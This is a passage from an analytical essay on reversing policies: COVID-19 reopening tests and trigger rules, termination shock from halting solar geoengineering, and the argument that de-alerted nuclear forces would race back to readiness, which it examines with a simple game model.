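The simplest exit plan is a fixed date. It gives hospitals, schools and businesses time to prepare, but the date may arrive just as a new variant does. England's roadmap of February 2021 tried to keep the advantage of dates while avoiding this problem. It set out four steps, with earliest dates running from 8 March to 21 June, and the government would take each one only if four tests were met:

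- The vaccination programme was continuing successfully.
- Vaccines were reducing hospital admissions and deaths.
- Infection rates did not risk a surge that hospitals could not sustain.
- New variants had not fundamentally changed the risks.

The steps were at least five weeks apart, which allowed four weeks for the effect of the previous step to show up in the data and one week to give people notice of the next. The wait matters because hospital admissions lag behind infections. If infections double every week and patients reach hospital ten days after infection, current infections are about 2.7 times as high as those that led to today's admissions. A government that takes its next step after only two weeks may be relying on figures that barely reflect the effect of the previous step.

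The tests changed the timetable in June 2021, when the government postponed the final step by four weeks, to 19 July, because of the Delta variant. The delay gave more people time to get a second vaccine dose. But none of the tests had a numerical threshold, so ministers had to judge whether the country had passed them, and outsiders could not check that judgment against a fixed standard.

Australia's 2021 national plan tied the main steps in easing restrictions to full vaccination of 70 and then 80 percent of people aged 16 and over. New South Wales ended its lockdown on 11 October, after passing the first threshold. An overall figure like this is easy to check, but it can hide low coverage among the people most at risk. Hong Kong's overall coverage would have looked reassuring while half of its old people lacked a second dose. A separate threshold for people over 70 or 80 would have exposed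 the problem.

A trigger rule allows restrictions to return after they are lifted. In March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London simulated such a rule for Great Britain in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. In their main illustration, schools and universities close and everyone cuts their contacts once more than 100 new patients need intensive care in a week. These restrictions end when the weekly number falls below 50. Sick people isolate and their households quarantine throughout.

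The thresholds for starting and ending restrictions have to differ, because with a single threshold, chance ups and downs would switch the restrictions on and off from week to week. The upper threshold, which starts them, must also be well below hospital capacity, since people infected before the restrictions start will keep arriving at hospitals for weeks. In the simulation, the restrictions were in force about two-thirds of the time. Few people became immune in each cycle, so infections returned whenever the restrictions ended. The rule repeatedly defers the epidemic, which makes sense mainly if a vaccine is on its way.

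It also depends on people repeatedly accepting the same restrictions. The *Phase Two Main Report* (2026) of the New Zealand Royal Commission of Inquiry COVID-19 Lessons Learned describes the public tiring of them just as more contagious variants made control harder.

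## Rapid warming if solar geoengineering stopped

Carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet for centuries, unlike an epidemic, which eventually runs short of people to infect. Reflective particles could mask this warming, but they would last only a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them. Researchers call the rapid warming that would follow a sudden stop a termination shock. Nobody has yet cooled the planet on purpose, so the evidence comes from volcanoes, climate models and the unintended effects of cleaner ship fuel.

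### How the masked warming returns

In the most studied design for solar geoengineering, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. Volcanoes do the same. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo released about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide, which cooled the planet by about 0.5 °C over the next two years, according to *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic paper on the risk of a sudden stop.

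While emissions continue, operators need more droplets each year to hold the temperature steady, and the warming that the droplets mask grows. *The Geoengineering Put* treats this masked warming as an "ecological debt" that shrinks only when people remove more carbon dioxide than they emit. *Tradeoffs inherent in solar geoengineering peak-shaving strategies* (2021) proposes calling the warming "suppressed" rather than "avoided".

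If the flights stopped, the cooling would fade slowly at first. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, calculate that 92 percent of the particles would remain after a month and that their number would take more than eight months to halve. The air and oceans also take time to warm. After a sudden change in the energy reaching the surface, about 7 percent of the eventual temperature change occurs within a month, a quarter within a year and half within a decade.

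The masked warming, M, which returns when the programme stops, is the rate at which the gases would have warmed the planet, times the share the particles offset, times the length of the programme. If the gases add 0.2 °C a decade for 50 years, M is 1 °C if the particles offset all of that warming and 0.5 °C if they offset half.

If solar geoengineering stops suddenly, the gap between the actual temperature and what it would have been without geoengineering shrinks roughly exponentially. In the model comparison described below, an initial gap of M shrinks to M·e^(−t/6.3) after t years, so about 80 percent of it closes in ten years. Greenhouse gases add another 0.2 °C of warming in that time.

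| Years of full masking | Masked warming | Warming in the decade after the stop | Multiple of the no-measure rate | Gap left after that decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 °C | 0.36 °C | 1.8 | 0.04 °C |
| 25 | 0.5 °C | 0.60 °C | 3 | 0.10 °C |
| 50 | 1.0 °C | 1.00 °C | 5 | 0.20 °C |

If solar geoengineering stopped, most of the warming that would have taken 50 years without it would occur within ten. This rapid warming, called a termination shock, is a snap-back rather than a rebound because the temperature need not rise above what it would have been without geoengineering.

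### Eleven models of a sudden stop

*The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management* (Jones, Haywood and colleagues, 2013) compared 11 climate models that ran the same experiment. Carbon dioxide rises by 1 percent a year from its pre-industrial level. For 50 years, the simulated sun dims just enough to offset the warming effect. The sun then returns to full strength at once, and the simulation continues for another 20 years. A second run of each model, with the same carbon dioxide but no dimming, shows the path without the measure.

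By year 50, the planet was on average 0.12 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times with solar dimming and 1.33 °C warmer without it. In the decade after dimming stopped, the planet warmed 4.1 times as fast as it did without dimming (2.4 to 7.0 times across the models), and global rainfall increased 6.9 times as fast. The Arctic warmed by about 2.4 °C in that decade, compared with 0.7 °C a decade without dimming.

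In the last ten years of the experiment, 10 of the 11 models were still cooler than in their runs without geoengineering, because the oceans had absorbed less heat during the decades of reduced sunlight. The other model was 0.05 °C warmer. The average across all 11 was about 0.2 °C cooler.

The experiment tests how far the models agree and does not forecast the effects of a real programme. It assumes that carbon dioxide rises by 1 percent a year, which is faster than the actual rise, and that full sunlight returns instantly, whereas real particles would take time to leave the air. The instant return matters little. In one model, the time constant (6.3 years in the formula above) was 6.4 years when sunlight returned instantly and 8.3 years in a separate experiment with particles. The models agreed much less about where rainfall would change, and they disagreed on whether plant growth would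 slow.

The experiment also assumes the same emissions with and without geoengineering. If the cooling made governments less willing to cut emissions, a sudden stop could cause a true rebound. Fear of a sudden stop might instead push countries to cut emissions faster, and *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) cites arguments for both possibilities. Cooler land and oceans would also absorb more carbon while the programme lasted.

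### How fast species would have to move

Plants and animals can survive warming by moving to cooler places, if they can move fast enough. The speed they need is the rate of warming divided by how quickly temperature changes with distance. If a region warms by 0.05 °C a year and the temperature falls by 0.01 °C per kilometre towards the pole, a species has to move 5 kilometres a year to stay at the same temperature.

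SRM360 cites a 2018 study that applied this measure to a fairly moderate programme. In its scenario, emissions peak around 2040, and yearly injections of a quarter of the sulphur dioxide that Pinatubo released mask part of the warming from 2020 until they stop abruptly in 2070. Over the next ten years, temperature zones on land move at a median speed of 10.4 kilometres a year, more than four times as fast as from 1960 to 2014. Species would have to move almost three times as fast as without geoengineering. In response to recent warming, animals have shifted their ranges by about 1.7 kilometres a year on average.

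Species need suitable rainfall as well as suitable temperatures. If geoengineering stopped, the zones of suitable temperature and rainfall on 29 percent of land would move at least twice as fast as they would have without it, and in directions more than 90 degrees apart, so a species following one zone would move away from the other.

These speeds measure exposure to danger and do not predict extinctions. A species that tolerates a wide range of temperatures may not need to move, and the warming would slow after the first decade. But a slow-moving species could die out during that decade even if it could have survived the same warming over 50 years.

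### The 2020 cut in ship sulphur

For decades, ships burning high-sulphur fuel accidentally cooled the planet because particles from their exhaust brightened clouds over the sea. On 1 January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, lowered the sulphur limit for fuel from 3.5 to 0.5 percent to protect public health, and ships' sulphur emissions fell by about 80 percent. Rain washes out such low-lying particles within days, so most of their cooling ended almost at once.

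Scientists express the effect as extra energy retained by the planet, in watts per square metre (W/m²). Jordan and Henry (2024), in *IMO2020 Regulations Accelerate Global Warming by up to 3 Years in UKESM1*, estimate it at 0.139 W/m². Estimates from other recent models range from 0.07 to 0.15. A higher published figure of 0.2 is an average over the oceans alone and is equivalent to about 0.14 for the whole planet, according to an expert comment released by the Science Media Centre. The expert also said that the study that produced the 0.2 figure may have counted some of the warming twice.

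The usual estimates imply very little warming. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 W/m² and eventually warms the planet by roughly 3 °C, so 0.1 W/m² would eventually add about 0.08 °C, half of it within a decade. Natural variation easily hides a change that small. *Radiative forcing from the 2020 shipping fuel regulation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect as large but hard to detect.

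The usual estimates of warming from the 2020 shipping regulations may be too low. Smith, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Modelling Studies Systematically Underestimate the Warming from IMO2020 Shipping Regulations*, argue that recent models make the particles in ship exhaust too large. If the particles are smaller, the same mass of sulphur produces many more of them, which makes clouds brighter. With sizes closer to those measured in exhaust, their model's estimate of the warming effect rose from 0.10 to between 0.19 and 0.31 W/m². It reached 0.41 W/m² when they also assumed that more of the sulphur turns into particles immediately.

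The published reviews of *Recent Modelling Studies* were mostly favourable, but two of the three reviewers thought it overstated its conclusions, which rest on a single model. The third, the atmospheric scientist Robert Wood, recommended publication with few changes, but he doubted that the results would be the same in a model that represented ship plumes realistically. He also asked why no estimate that combines models with observations exceeds 0.14 W/m².

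Even a forcing of 0.41 W/m² would add only about 0.17 °C in the first decade. The ship rule is good evidence that removing reflective particles unmasks warming, but its effect was too small to show what a termination shock would do.

### Backups and independent operators

Parker and Irvine argue that a termination shock is easier to avoid than most earlier work assumed. A shock would occur only if the particles were masking a lot of warming, the flights stopped suddenly, and nobody resumed them for many months.

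By one estimate, stopping suddenly becomes dangerous once a programme provides more than a few tenths of a degree of cooling. If 0.2 °C of extra warming per decade is tolerable and half of the masked warming returns within a decade, a programme could safely mask 0.4 °C. But in the models that Jones and colleagues compared, about 80 percent returned within a decade, which would lower the limit to 0.25 °C. In either case, a small programme could stop at once if it turned out to have bad side effects.

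A larger programme would have months to recover from an interruption. SRM360 cites a simulation in which a large programme stops for one year, loses about 20 percent of its cooling and soon regains it. Such a programme would probably need hundreds of aircraft at many airfields, so a local attack or earthquake would disable only some of them. Any capable country with spare aircraft could replace the disabled ones.

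Cost would rarely prevent a country from starting a new programme. Parker and Irvine assume $50 billion for the first year. That would exceed 1 percent of the combined output of the 20 largest economies only if their output fell by more than 90 percent. For comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21 percent. However, this calculation assumes that a country with enough money could also find the pilots, fuel and sulphur it needed soon after a disaster.

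A government that wanted to end the cooling would also have to stop every other country from continuing it. Parker and Irvine acknowledge that this protection might also leave poor countries harmed by the programme unable to end it. Critics say their argument relies on far too much cooperation and trust between states. Parker and Irvine themselves note that societies sometimes neglect obvious precautions, as New Orleans did before Hurricane Katrina.

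### When a catastrophe removes every backup

Having several operators makes a system much safer only if they are unlikely to fail together. Suppose three countries each have a 10 percent chance of having to stop their flights. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three stop is 0.1 percent. If there is also a 1 percent chance of a global war that grounds everyone, the chance rises to about 1.1 percent, and adding a fourth country hardly reduces it.

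Baum and colleagues agree that operators would have a strong incentive to continue solar geoengineering and that, if one region collapsed, other countries could take over the programme and then phase it out. But a nuclear war or a severe pandemic could leave no country able to do this. The survivors would then face warming of perhaps several degrees in a decade, probably without fertiliser, fuel, trade or weather forecasts. Farmers might not know which crops to plant, or might not have seeds suited to the new climate.

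A nuclear war could cool the planet sharply with smoke from burning cities, then warm it rapidly as both the smoke and the geoengineering particles cleared.

Baum and colleagues cannot rule out human extinction, but they present the scenario as exploratory and do not estimate its probability. They also argue that geoengineering might help in such a disaster, because a society spared decades of warming might be stronger when it struck, and because some of the worst effects of heat, such as ice sheet collapse, take a long time. Parker and Irvine accept that backups would not help after a global catastrophe, but note that a collapse of farming or health care would also add to the suffering. The danger from rapid warming is smaller if the particles are masking less warming when the catastrophe happens.

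### How slowly to phase it out

Phasing out solar geoengineering gradually slows the return of the warming it masked. If a programme masks M degrees and operators phase it out evenly over T decades, the planet warms by roughly M/T degrees per decade, plus whatever greenhouse gases add. Parker and Irvine suggest limiting M/T to 0.2 °C per decade, which means taking 50 years to phase out each degree of cooling. A limit of 0.5 °C per decade would shorten this to 20 years, but most researchers consider warming at that rate dangerous.

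Some recent modelling uses much faster schedules. *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention* (2026) simulates ending solar geoengineering evenly over five years, starting in 2050, 2060 or 2070, and calls this a rapid cessation. Under Parker and Irvine's rule, five years would be long enough only for a programme that masked 0.1 °C of warming.

Emissions matter as much as the phase-out schedule. Suppose operators phase out 1 °C of cooling over 50 years. If greenhouse gases are still adding 0.2 °C of warming a decade, the planet warms by 0.4 °C a decade, twice the suggested limit. If net emissions have fallen to about zero, it warms by about 0.2 °C a decade and ends up 1 °C warmer. To prevent any warming, people would have to remove carbon dioxide fast enough to cool the planet by 0.2 °C a decade.

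The planet warms by roughly 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted. If removing that amount cools the planet equally, offsetting the phase-out of solar geoengineering would take net removal of about 44 billion tonnes a year, slightly more than the world now emits. At 10 billion tonnes a year, removing 1 °C of warming would take about 220 years. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (2026) puts the current capacity of engineered removal, which excludes forests, at about 100,000 tonnes a year.

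Ending solar geoengineering without rapid warming therefore requires a slow taper, with net emissions close to zero or carbon dioxide removal already under way at scale. While emissions continue, every ten years of full masking adds ten years to the taper, at a warming rate of 0.2 °C a decade.

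## The argument that de-alerted nuclear forces would race to re-alert

A slow taper makes the end of solar geoengineering safer, but a slow return to nuclear readiness could be dangerous because a rival might attack before it is complete. Kristensen and McKinzie (2012) write in *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* that opponents of de-alerting use this argument more than any other. If the opponents are right, re-alerting in a crisis could cause a rebound, raising the risk of war above what it would have been had the weapons stayed on alert.

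### Why some missiles can launch within minutes

A nuclear weapon is on alert when its crew can launch it soon after receiving an order. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that the United States and Russia each had about 900 warheads on alert in 2012. The pressure to launch quickly mostly concerns land-based missiles, because they stand in silos whose locations the other side knows, and a Russian missile could reach the United States in under 30 minutes.

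Launching the American missiles before an attack destroys them, a practice called launch on warning, leaves little time for each step. Kristensen and McKinzie quote estimates from a group that included General James Cartwright, a former head of US nuclear forces:

- Early-warning crews may have three minutes to report whether the attack is real.
- Senior commanders may have 30 seconds to brief the president.
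- The president has at most 12 minutes to decide.
- Crews have two minutes to launch missiles from silos.

Neither government has made launch on warning its official policy, but both keep the option. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, recounts an argument by the researcher Bruce Blair that leaders might have little choice. An attack would wreck the communications needed to direct a retaliation, so a leader who waited might never be able to retaliate on the planned scale. General Lee Butler, another former commander of US nuclear forces, described similar pressure in an interview quoted by Karas (2001), in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*. Butler said war planners were ordered to ensure that 80 percent of the enemy's nuclear forces were destroyed. When they realised they could not do this after absorbing an attack, they built a system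 that pushed the president towards launching before the first enemy warhead arrived.

The warning might be false. US warning systems gave false readings in 1979 and 1980, and in January 1995 Russian radar picked up a scientific rocket launched from Norway. The Norwegians had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not got through, and President Yeltsin heard within minutes that it might be an American missile. The Russian military soon decided that the rocket posed no threat. Karas thinks a rapid nuclear response was unlikely anyway, because a surprise attack in calm times was so improbable. He considers a false alarm more dangerous during a crisis, because leaders may already expect an attack.

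De-alerting would make launch preparations take longer than a missile's flight, so leaders would find out whether a warning was true before they could respond. Deaile and Mauroni (2015), in *The Need for Nuclear Alerts*, object that a president doesn't have to decide within minutes and can choose to wait for clear evidence. The rules allow that, but Blair and Butler were describing forces and war plans that make waiting look very dangerous.

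### How a race could start

Colin Powell, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, raised part of the problem around 1989 when he warned that loading nuclear weapons onto ships at a time of rising tension could send an exaggerated signal. Karas traces the later warning of a "dangerous race to re-alert" to a 1997 article by Walter Slocombe, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy.

Slocombe had already used similar reasoning against abolishing nuclear weapons, in testimony published in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *The Future of Nuclear Deterrence* (1997). He said that in a grave crisis between countries that had given up their weapons, the first question for each would be when to start a secret programme so that no other country rearmed before it did.

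Governments with de-alerted forces might each fear that war will come while their weapons are unusable. One might start restoring its weapons, perhaps only as a precaution. Its rival would see activity at missile bases that looks like preparation for an attack, and would start restoring its own. Whichever side finishes first may be tempted to strike, even if its leaders are not aggressive, because they may believe the opponent will attack as soon as it catches up.

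The Obama administration accepted this reasoning. As a candidate, Obama had promised to work with Russia to take missiles off "hair-trigger alert", but his 2010 nuclear posture review kept nearly all land-based missiles on alert and many submarines at sea. Kristensen and McKinzie point out that governments have never published the analysis behind such conclusions.

Even without a race, de-alerting could make a crisis harder to manage. In *Nuclear "De-Alerting" and Effective Decision Time* (2010), Ford explains the fear that de-alerting would force leaders into "provocative steps earlier in a crisis". If missiles take three days to restore, a president who wants them ready by Friday must give the order on Tuesday, when talks might still succeed. A president whose missiles were already on alert would not need to give that order. A 1998 British defence review similarly warned that storing warheads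 ashore could force a government into "earlier and hastier decision making".

Both camps therefore claim that their policy gives leaders more time. Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, told Congress that land-based missiles give the president "the most time to consider options" because they can be launched promptly. Cartwright's group said the same missiles severely constrain the president's deliberation. Both can be right, because keeping missiles on alert can give leaders more time in the days before any attack warning but less in the minutes after one.

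Ford adds that the two sides would need to be able to re-alert at very similar speeds. Suppose one side needs 24 hours and the other needs 72, and the slower side notices its rival's preparations after six hours and starts re-alerting at once. The faster side is ready 54 hours before the slower one. If both need 72 hours, the gap is only six hours, which is the time it took to notice. Lengthening both processes equally does not widen the gap, but equal speeds are hard to arrange when one country relies on submarines and the other on mobile land-based missiles. Ford cites a Russian view that ensuring equal times while enforcing the rules is "an almost insoluble task".

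Sceptics often compare re-alerting to the mobilisation of Europe's armies in 1914. Germany's war plan depended on reaching its main objectives before Russia finished mobilising, so one country's mobilisation pushed the others towards war. The comparison is strongest if the side that finishes first gains a military advantage. Germany could hope to win by moving fast, whereas a country that struck first with nuclear weapons could still lose its cities if a few enemy submarines survived.

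### When a government would re-alert

A small game shows what makes a race more or less likely. Two governments have de-alerted, and in a crisis each must decide whether to re-alert or wait. Re-alerting inflames the crisis, at a cost of c. Waiting costs nothing if the other side also waits, but it costs V if the other side re-alerts and catches this one unready. If p is the chance that a government gives to the other side re-alerting, the expected cost of waiting is p × V. The government therefore re-alerts if

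p × V > c

As an illustration, suppose c = 1 and V = 10. A government then re-alerts once p passes 10 percent. If it also has submarines that could retaliate from hiding, being caught with unready land-based missiles does less harm, so V is lower. If V is 2, say, the government re-alerts only once p passes 50 percent.

In both cases, the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. If each is confident that the other will wait, both wait and lose nothing, but if each expects the other to re-alert, both re-alert and lose 1 each. Fear alone can therefore start a race, even though both sides would prefer that neither re-alert.

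The higher threshold makes a first move less likely, but it does not stop a race that has begun. Once a government knows that its rival is re-alerting, p is 100 percent, and the government re-alerts too if its V is greater than c. Only a government whose V is below c stays de-alerted whatever its rival does.

If only one side de-alerts, p is 100 percent from the start, because the other side's weapons are already on alert. A 1998 study by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory concluded that de-alerting would be extremely destabilising, but Kristensen and McKinzie note that it appears to assume that only one side de-alerts. The study is therefore weak evidence against de-alerting by both sides.

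The game also helps with a dispute about inspections. According to Ford, sceptics worry that reliable verification would speed up a race, since each side would learn at once that the other had started. Suppose a government puts p at 5 percent and then sees unusual traffic at a missile base in satellite images. If such traffic appears in 60 percent of cases when the other side is re-alerting and 10 percent of cases when it isn't, p rises to 24 percent. The government would then re-alert if V is 10, but not if V is 2.

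If inspectors at the base detected 90 percent of real re-alertings and raised a false alarm only 1 percent of the time, an alarm would raise p to 83 percent, enough to trigger re-alerting in both cases. The sceptics are right that good verification makes a real re-alerting hard to ignore. But it would also cut the number of false alarms to a tenth, so fewer races would start by mistake, and early notice would shorten the time that the slower side was exposed.

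Poor verification could also let each side secretly keep some weapons on alert while believing that the other has none. One of them could then attack, believing its opponent was defenceless, and the opponent would fire back at once.

### Whether submarines remove the reason to race

The simplest reply is that nobody needs to re-alert land-based missiles. Wright (2016), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Myth of the “Re-Alerting Race”*, argues that American submarines at sea already deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them. Re-alerting the land-based missiles in a crisis would add little protection and would raise the risk of a mistaken launch just when leaders are most likely to believe a false alarm. In the game, V is therefore below c. Wright would also abolish the option of launching on warning, so a president would have no use for missiles ready within minutes.

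A 2012 Pentagon report quoted by Kristensen and McKinzie supports Wright's view of the submarines. It concluded that a Russian first strike that destroyed the US ability to retaliate "will most likely not occur". It said even a large increase in Russian nuclear forces would have "little to no effect" on that ability, mainly because of the submarines at sea.

Deaile and Mauroni, who worked at a US Air Force research centre, reply that relying on submarines puts all the risk into one option. An enemy might learn to detect them at sea or watch the few that leave port. Deaile and Mauroni name no technology that can detect submarines at sea, but even a modest chance of detection affects the game. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that an enemy can find the submarines, and that V is 10 if it can and 2 if it cannot. The average V is then 4, and the threshold for re-alerting falls from 50 to 25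 percent. The worst time to discover such a weakness would be during a crisis, because a government that found out earlier could restore its other forces while relations were calm.

Deaile and Mauroni also argue that the land-based missiles protect the country by their number, because an attacker would need more than 500 weapons to destroy 450 silos and 45 launch control centres. De-alerting would preserve this protection if the missiles stayed armed in their silos and only took longer to launch, but would mostly remove it if the warheads were kept at a few storage sites.

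Wright's argument is also about American forces, and Russia may have a higher V. Karas wrote in 1998 that Russia kept most of its missile submarines in port, where they were vulnerable, and reportedly had only two regularly at sea. Russia might therefore want its land-based missiles ready in a crisis even if the United States did not re-alert its own. The American submarines that make the United States feel secure could be part of the reason, because their missiles can also hit Russian silos. If only Russia re-alerted, there would be no race, but its leaders would have missiles on alert during a crisis, when a false alarm is most dangerous.

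War plans can keep V high even when a country has submarines that no enemy can find. A few surviving submarines may be enough to deter an attack, but a plan to destroy most of the enemy's remaining nuclear weapons, like the planning Butler described, fails if the land-based missiles are lost. Kristensen and McKinzie think much of the dispute comes from this difference between deterring a war and fighting one.

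A president can change such a plan. Brown and Lewis propose instructing the military to prepare to wait days before any retaliation, rather than having to respond promptly. Some forces would stay on alert. If a government de-alerted its missiles but kept its old war plans, its commanders would have a strong reason to demand re-alerting as soon as a crisis began.

Surviving submarines are also of little use if nobody can send them orders. Ford therefore recommends missile defences and command systems that could withstand an attack, so that leaders would not need to rush even with missiles on alert. Better command systems would lower V whether or not a country de-alerted. Missile defences, though, might raise V for the other side, because its few surviving missiles would have to get past them.

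### Crisis plans that already carry the danger

Kristensen and McKinzie call the argument about a re-alerting race a "straw man", partly because the United States and Russia already plan to raise the readiness of their forces in a crisis. In 2012 only about a third of each country's strategic warheads were on alert. In a crisis, the United States would send more submarines to sea, arm its bombers and disperse them to other bases. Russia could see much of this and might think the United States was preparing to attack. Kristensen and McKinzie conclude that if a race to re-alert would be destabilising for de-alerted forces, it would be just as destabilising for today's forces.

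Keeping missiles on alert does not remove the danger of a race. Some of that danger exists without de-alerting, so a fair test should count only what de-alerting adds. But the danger is not necessarily as large when forces are on alert. Today, a government that chose not to raise its readiness would still have hundreds of warheads ready to launch, so its V is probably lower than it would be if everything were off alert. Raising the readiness of forces that are already largely on alert may also attract less notice. Ford cites Blair's observation that US intelligence apparently missed some Soviet alerts during the Cold War.

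Ford also finds support for the objection in the work of Blair, one of the best-known advocates of de-alerting. Blair has written that countries bringing weapons back to readiness in a crisis would be prone to "breakneck re-alerting". In another essay, he argued that forces already on alert and inactive weapons that an enemy could not destroy would help steady a crisis. This suggests keeping some secure forces ready while de-alerting vulnerable ones, much as Wright proposes.

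Kristensen and McKinzie go further, arguing that even submarines need not be on alert as long as enough are hidden at sea. They also believe that countries could arrange de-alerted forces so that neither side gained by racing to re-alert. Kristensen writes in *Nuclear De-Alerting Panel at the United Nations* that Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had served at a research centre of the Russian General Staff, and his co-authors likewise found that large cuts in alert levels need not make a crisis unstable.

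Past crises offer little direct evidence. In October 1973 the United States raised its nuclear alert to deter the Soviet Union from intervening alone in the war between Egypt and Israel. No nuclear war followed, but the United States already had missiles on alert, so the case doesn't test how de-alerted forces would behave. It does show that leaders sometimes raise readiness as a signal. In the game, a government that wants to send such a signal has a lower c, and so a lower threshold for re-alerting.

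### Weighing rare crises against calm years

Whether de-alerting reduces the overall risk of war depends on how often crises occur and what governments do in them. Suppose a serious crisis comes once every 20 years, and a re-alerting race adds 1 percentage point to the chance of war each time. The race then adds an average of 0.05 percentage points a year, so de-alerting reduces the overall risk only if it cuts the yearly risk of accidental war by more than that. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has reliable figures.

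Karas points out that an accidental war is most likely to begin with a false alarm during a crisis, which is also when governments might re-alert their weapons. If they did, de-alerting would protect them mainly in calm periods, when they are already likely to recognise a false alarm.

Suppose the risk of accidental war with missiles on alert averages 0.1 percent a year, and three-quarters of it comes from crises. If governments re-alert in every crisis, de-alerting can remove at most the 0.025 percentage points that come from calm periods, which is less than the 0.05 points the races add. If they keep missiles off alert throughout every crisis, de-alerting could remove up to the full 0.1 points, and there would be no race. The main remaining danger would be an attack by an enemy that had found a way to destroy the submarines.

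## De-alerting designs and the record since 1991

Whether de-alerted forces would race back to readiness depends partly on how governments take them off alert. A delay of a few hours in returning to readiness is enough to prevent a launch on a false warning. A delay of weeks also gives leaders time to settle a crisis, but it can leave the weapons easier to destroy.

### How long each design takes to reverse

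The times in the table come mainly from Karas and from Blair, in *De-alerting Strategic Forces*.

| Design | Time to return to readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling a missile's power, guidance or launch circuit | Hours to days | Inspectors may miss a hidden backup |
| Blocking silo doors | Hours for each silo | Explosives might clear a door quickly |
| Keeping submarines at sea out of launch readiness | Hours to three days | The other side cannot see it |
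| Storing warheads near their missiles | Days to weeks | Losing either part disables the weapon |
| Moving warheads to central depots | Weeks to months for a large force | A few weapons could destroy a depot |

The design that could be introduced fastest uses existing equipment. Crews would flip a safety switch in each silo of the US Minuteman force, cutting the missile off from outside launch signals. Trident submarines would go on patrol without certain electronic devices on their launch tubes. Blair estimates that restoring most of the force to alert would take about 24 hours.

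Bailey and Barish (1998), in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, object that crews could reverse such changes to silo missiles within hours and that inspectors could hardly verify them. They also object that storing the removed parts on board a submarine would add only a trivial delay, while storing them on land would force the submarine out of hiding to fetch them. Karas is more hopeful about silos, because sensors on the doors would reveal work at many silos at once, as long as nobody could restore a missile without opening its door.

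A cruder proposal is to pile rocks on the doors so that a crew needs a bulldozer to get the missile out. Inspectors would have to visit, because a real pile and a fake one would look the same in satellite photographs. Crews would also have to clear the door for every repair, and Russian crews would have had to do this more often because their ageing liquid-fuelled missiles needed more maintenance.

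US submarines already travel to their patrol areas on "modified alert", unable to fire at once, and they could stay that way after they arrive. Global Zero's *NEW REPORT* proposes keeping them 24 to 72 hours from launch. Since nobody outside a submarine can check its alert status, Karas also considers patrols too far away for the missiles to reach Russia. Russia could ask a particular submarine to surface within a few hours, which would confirm its position without revealing where the others were. Russia could not keep its own submarines out of range in return, because the few it had on patrol stayed close to home and carried long-range missiles.

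Removing warheads causes the longest delays. In one of Blair's designs, half of the 450 Minuteman silos hold missiles without warheads and the other half hold the warheads. An attacker would still have to destroy hundreds of hardened targets, but only half as many as before, because destroying a missile also makes its stored warhead temporarily useless. Warheads stored in central depots are easier to guard and inspect, but an attacker would have far fewer targets to destroy.

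### When one side is ready first

Suppose one country needs 6 hours to restore its missiles and its rival needs 24. If both start at the same time, the faster country has 18 hours in which it can fire and the slower one cannot fire back with those missiles.

Making each missile take equally long to restore would not fully solve this, because some missiles carry more warheads than others. If each side restores ten missiles a day, but one side's missiles carry ten warheads each and the other's carry one, after three days the first side will have restored 300 warheads and the second 30. Karas raised this problem because some Russian missiles carried ten warheads. The United States, however, could put bombers back on alert within days, long before Russia could reload many missiles. Karas quotes an estimate by Blair that reloading U.S. land-based missiles might have taken years because the Air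 Force had too few vehicles, work bays and trained crews.

Governments could buy more equipment and rehearse returning weapons to alert, but Bailey and Barish warn that each would then try to do it faster than the other and might neglect safety. Without rehearsals, crews would be returning nuclear weapons to alert in a crisis with little practice.

### The Sandia criteria

Karas wrote his study in 1998 at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, which issued it in 2001. He judged each measure by five criteria:

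- *Visibility*: the other side can verify that the weapons are off alert.
- *Cost*: neither country finds the measure or its monitoring too expensive.
- *Survivability*: the measure does not leave either side's forces too easy to destroy.
- *Timing*: both sides need about the same time to re-alert.
- *Arms talks*: the measure does not hold up the treaties then under negotiation.

He found no measure that convincingly met all five, mainly because the two countries' forces were so different. Removing warheads from submarines in port would have been expensive for the US Navy, but it would not necessarily have reduced the number of American warheads at sea. Russia would have lost far more, because it relied on being able to fire from port. Russia also had missiles on trucks, and the United States had no equivalent to disable. If both countries had removed the warheads from their silo missiles,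 American submarines could still have attacked the Russian silos.

Karas acknowledges that the result depends on how strictly one applies the criteria. Imperfect inspections and unequal re-alerting times are tolerable to someone who thinks a few hundred well-hidden warheads deter any attack, but not to someone who thinks deterrence requires much more.

A de-alerting measure can be useful even if the other side cannot see it. *Reframing Nuclear De-Alert* (EastWest Institute, 2009), a report on a meeting of American and Russian experts, includes an argument for such hidden measures. A country that secretly slows its own launch procedures is less likely to fire on a false alarm, and if it speeds them up again in a crisis, its rival sees nothing to react to. But the rival also has no reason to slow its own procedures.

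Karas thought the same measures had more promise for missiles that the START II treaty was due to eliminate, since nobody would plan to re-alert those. But the two countries abandoned START II after the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

### The UNIDIR simulation

In a study published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Kristensen and McKinzie asked whether the winner of a re-alerting race would gain anything by attacking. They start with a case that favours the attacker. Two imaginary countries, Blue and Red, each have ten missiles in silos, with ten warheads on each missile. In a crisis, both hurry to make their missiles ready.

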